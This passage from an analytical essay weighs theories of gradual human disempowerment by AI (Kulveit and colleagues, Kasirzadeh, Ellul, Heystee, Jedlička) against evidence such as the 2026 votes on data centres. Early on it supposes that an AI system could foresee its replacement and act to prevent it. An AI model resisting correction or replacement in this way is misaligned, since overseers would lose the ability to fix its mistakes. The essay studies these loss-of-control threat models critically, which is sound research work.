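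People haven't permanently lost control if they can still correct the mistake, so Clarke asks what might prevent them. Organisations that gave up their AI systems could lose out to rivals, the people who profit could lobby against change, and it could be truly unclear whether anything was wrong. Clarke expects these obstacles mainly to delay correction. The loss would be permanent only if society became unable to function without the systems, or if the systems themselves opposed the correction.

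Opposition of that kind makes instrumental convergence relevant again. If the police decided to replace their system with one that counted actual burglaries, the number of reports might rise. A system that could foresee that rise would have the same reason as the lights agent to prevent its replacement. Clarke's historical example also ends with somebody seeking power. Māori chiefs in New Zealand bought British guns because their rivals had them. Trade made the chiefs better off at first, but they lost much of their control when the British confiscated land. A permanent loss of control without any power-seeking would therefore have to come mostly from dependence.

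### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are also concerned with dependence, but mainly with institutions' dependence on people. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but more because none of these institutions can function without human work and thought. AI could end that dependence even if every system did what its owner wanted.

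| | What people contribute now | How this protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, which receives about 60 percent of American GDP | Workers have money to spend, so firms make what they want | Firms buy AI labour, and less money reaches workers |
| State | Taxes, and the work of soldiers, police and officials | Governments have reason to educate people, and officials can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines enforce the law |
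| Culture | Adopting ideas and passing them on | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them | AI systems create, select and spread ideas |

People might not feel poor while this was happening. Suppose their income grows by 2 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 percent, increasingly through AI-run firms trading with each other. After 30 years people are 81 percent richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run firms outbid people for so much land and energy that people could no longer afford necessities.

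Their main evidence about the state comes from countries that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Norway is an exception, since it has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions in which people built them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, army and oil platforms, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

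Dependence doesn't always protect the people depended on. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally, because they could punish or kill anyone who refused to work. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation, that institutions serve people because they need them, is therefore incomplete, and laws and moral beliefs must be part of the reason. Still, even a planter had a reason to keep his workers alive, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove that reason too.

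Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the government tax AI companies and share out the money would shift the problem to people's relationship with the government. A government that paid everyone's income would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful AI system causes suddenly, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse. People living through this would probably see plenty of trouble before the collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could look like prosperity for decades.

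### Ellul's society still needed people

Gradual disempowerment closely resembles Ellul's theory if we restate his theory with people as the only agents. People adopt the method that scores best, each change creates a need for others, and those who abstain lose to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues write that anyone who resists "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", a claim that would fit in Ellul's *The Technological Society*. Christiano's substitutes for real goals also resemble Winner's reverse adaptation, as when a speed-reading course measures success in words per minute.

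The theories differ over what happens to people. Technique exists only when people practise it, so Ellul's society has to train them, amuse them and teach them to want what it offers. Winner's power company advertises because it needs customers and lobbies because it needs friendly regulators. A company that used AI workers and sold to other AI-run companies would have much less reason to change what people wanted, and could ignore them.

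The systems Ellul and Winner described would all stop if everyone stopped cooperating. Replacing workers with AI would remove that safeguard, since each job AI takes over makes a general strike a little less disruptive. Through gradual disempowerment, a system that depends on people's cooperation could therefore become one that continues without it, even though nobody planned the change.

### Had people already lost control?

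Heystee argues that, on Ellul's account, Bostrom makes three mistakes: he expects the danger to come from an identifiable machine, he assumes that people can still direct how AI develops, and he fears a future loss of control that has already happened. Heystee avoids calling technique "rogue" because the word suggests a conflict between technology and people, whereas most people willingly take part.

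Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. A society organised for maximum efficiency is supposed to fit this description, because efficiency is a technical end and not a human one.

But people are always efficient at something, often something they want. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to purify water is serving an old human purpose. To show that society works against human interests, Heystee would need to show that when efficiency conflicts with what people want, efficiency usually prevails. It sometimes does, but Frankfurt airport has banned scheduled flights in the middle of the night since 2011 so that people nearby can sleep. A follower of Ellul could answer that rested workers are more productive. But if every limit on efficiency counts as a hidden form of efficiency, no evidence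 could count against the theory.

A better reply, from Heystee, is that a technological society teaches people to choose goals that suit it, so their approval doesn't show that they are in control. This is partly right, but people in the traditional societies that Heystee contrasts with ours also learned their goals from those around them, so learned goals alone don't show that people have lost control.

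Heystee also acknowledges Ellul's concession that enough individuals could change society's direction. That makes it hard to claim that there is no way back, though the way may not be obvious. "Organised for efficiency" therefore supports the weaker conclusion that nobody steers society as a whole. If people had already lost control completely, AI would have little left to take from them, but they still have some control. Dockers, for example, can close a port by going on strike.

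The first of Heystee's three criticisms is much stronger. Someone who watches only for a rogue machine could miss a loss of control that involved no particular machine. Kulveit and colleagues make the same criticism of most writing on AI risk.

### Who would be replacing people?

Several STS rebuttals failed in the case of the lights agent because it chose its own actions. They apply fully to gradual disempowerment, which nobody attributes to a single agent.

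Kulveit and colleagues warn that states might become "self-serving entities". A critic of treating states as agents would ask who in the government was doing this. Somebody, perhaps a minister with a budget to balance, has to sign the contract to replace tax inspectors with AI, and voters can find out who signed it.

Melman's claim that people are captives only of other people is also harder to answer here. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners are still in control, and everyone else has lost power to them. That would be bad, but it is a familiar political problem. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and that if they had lost the ability to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period he described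 might be short.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners may lose control too. AI systems could make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to check, and an owner who slowed them down would fall behind competitors. This is plausible, but shareholders don't follow most of what their company does, and they can still replace its directors. The reply works only if owners lose the ability to give even broad instructions, or if competition keeps them from giving the ones they would like.

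Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that they think AI will take, which would leave employers with little choice but to use AI. This is performativity, in which a forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and it depends on people believing the forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals kept training them, and in 2025 the United States still had too few.

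### Feedback that resists

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines many of these criticisms and applies them to both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. In their scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. His main complaint is that these scenarios leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. People organise, strike and vote when they lose their jobs or privacy, and he finds it implausible that a whole society would slide into disaster without serious opposition.

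He also expects countries to take different approaches to AI. In 1846, an Act of Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over track width, and he thinks early political decisions about AI could have equally lasting effects. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so he doubts that any disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. They could reply that competition between countries would reduce these differences.

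Predictions about AI can also change what happens. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that happens because people expect very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If enough people believe a warning about disempowerment, they may prevent the disempowerment, making the warning false.

Jedlička is a little unfair to the people he criticises, because they have considered resistance and predict that it will fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes, elections and protests, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, and thinks that some countries "may really put on the brakes" but would then fall behind. The disagreement is therefore about how strong resistance would be.

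Past revolts against machines provide evidence for both sides. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

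### The votes against data centres

American voters recently provided some negative feedback on the growth of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, they voted on 41 local measures in ten states and favoured limiting development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

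Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution, and the years Black environmental organisers had already spent on the issue. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the speed of construction.

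None of these is a fear of gradual disempowerment, but people can slow a process without understanding it, as American electricity customers did in the 1970s.

The votes could still have little effect on AI as a whole. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but a company can look for a site in the next county. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres, and some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. According to Trapnell, 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary one, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making data centres central to his campaign.

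### Would resistance still work later?

The towns could say no because the companies needed their land, water and permission. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance generally relies on the economic and political influence that people would be losing. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, one of Jedlička's examples, lasted 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI. It worked because the studios couldn't get good scripts without the writers. If AI had been able to write them, the studios could have waited much longer. Protest could also weaken if police used AI to predict demonstrations and break them up early.

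Both sides may be right about different stages. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of a country's work, that people's anger is proportional to *a*, and that their leverage is the share of work they still do, 1 − *a*. If the force of resistance is anger multiplied by leverage, it equals

*a* × (1 − *a*)

This is 0.09 when AI does 10 percent of the work, 0.25 when it does half, and 0.09 again when it does 90 percent. Resistance would grow at first, as Jedlička expects, and then fade, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. People would have their best chance to resist somewhere in the middle, and laws they passed then might remain in force after they lost their leverage.

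The formula leaves out voting, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies, and governments spend heavily on them. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after the economy stops needing their labour. It isn't conclusive, because pensioners can rely on workers, officials and soldiers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone lived like a pensioner and machines did the work of the officials and soldiers, there would be fewer such people to rely on.

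Loudoun County in Virginia is a small test of whether a government that gets money from AI stops responding to its residents. Data centres pay a large share of the county's taxes, which makes it a little like an oil state. In 2025, after residents complained, its elected supervisors ended the automatic right to build new data centres in parts of the county. The supervisors still needed residents' votes, and they could risk annoying the companies, which couldn't easily move their existing data centres.
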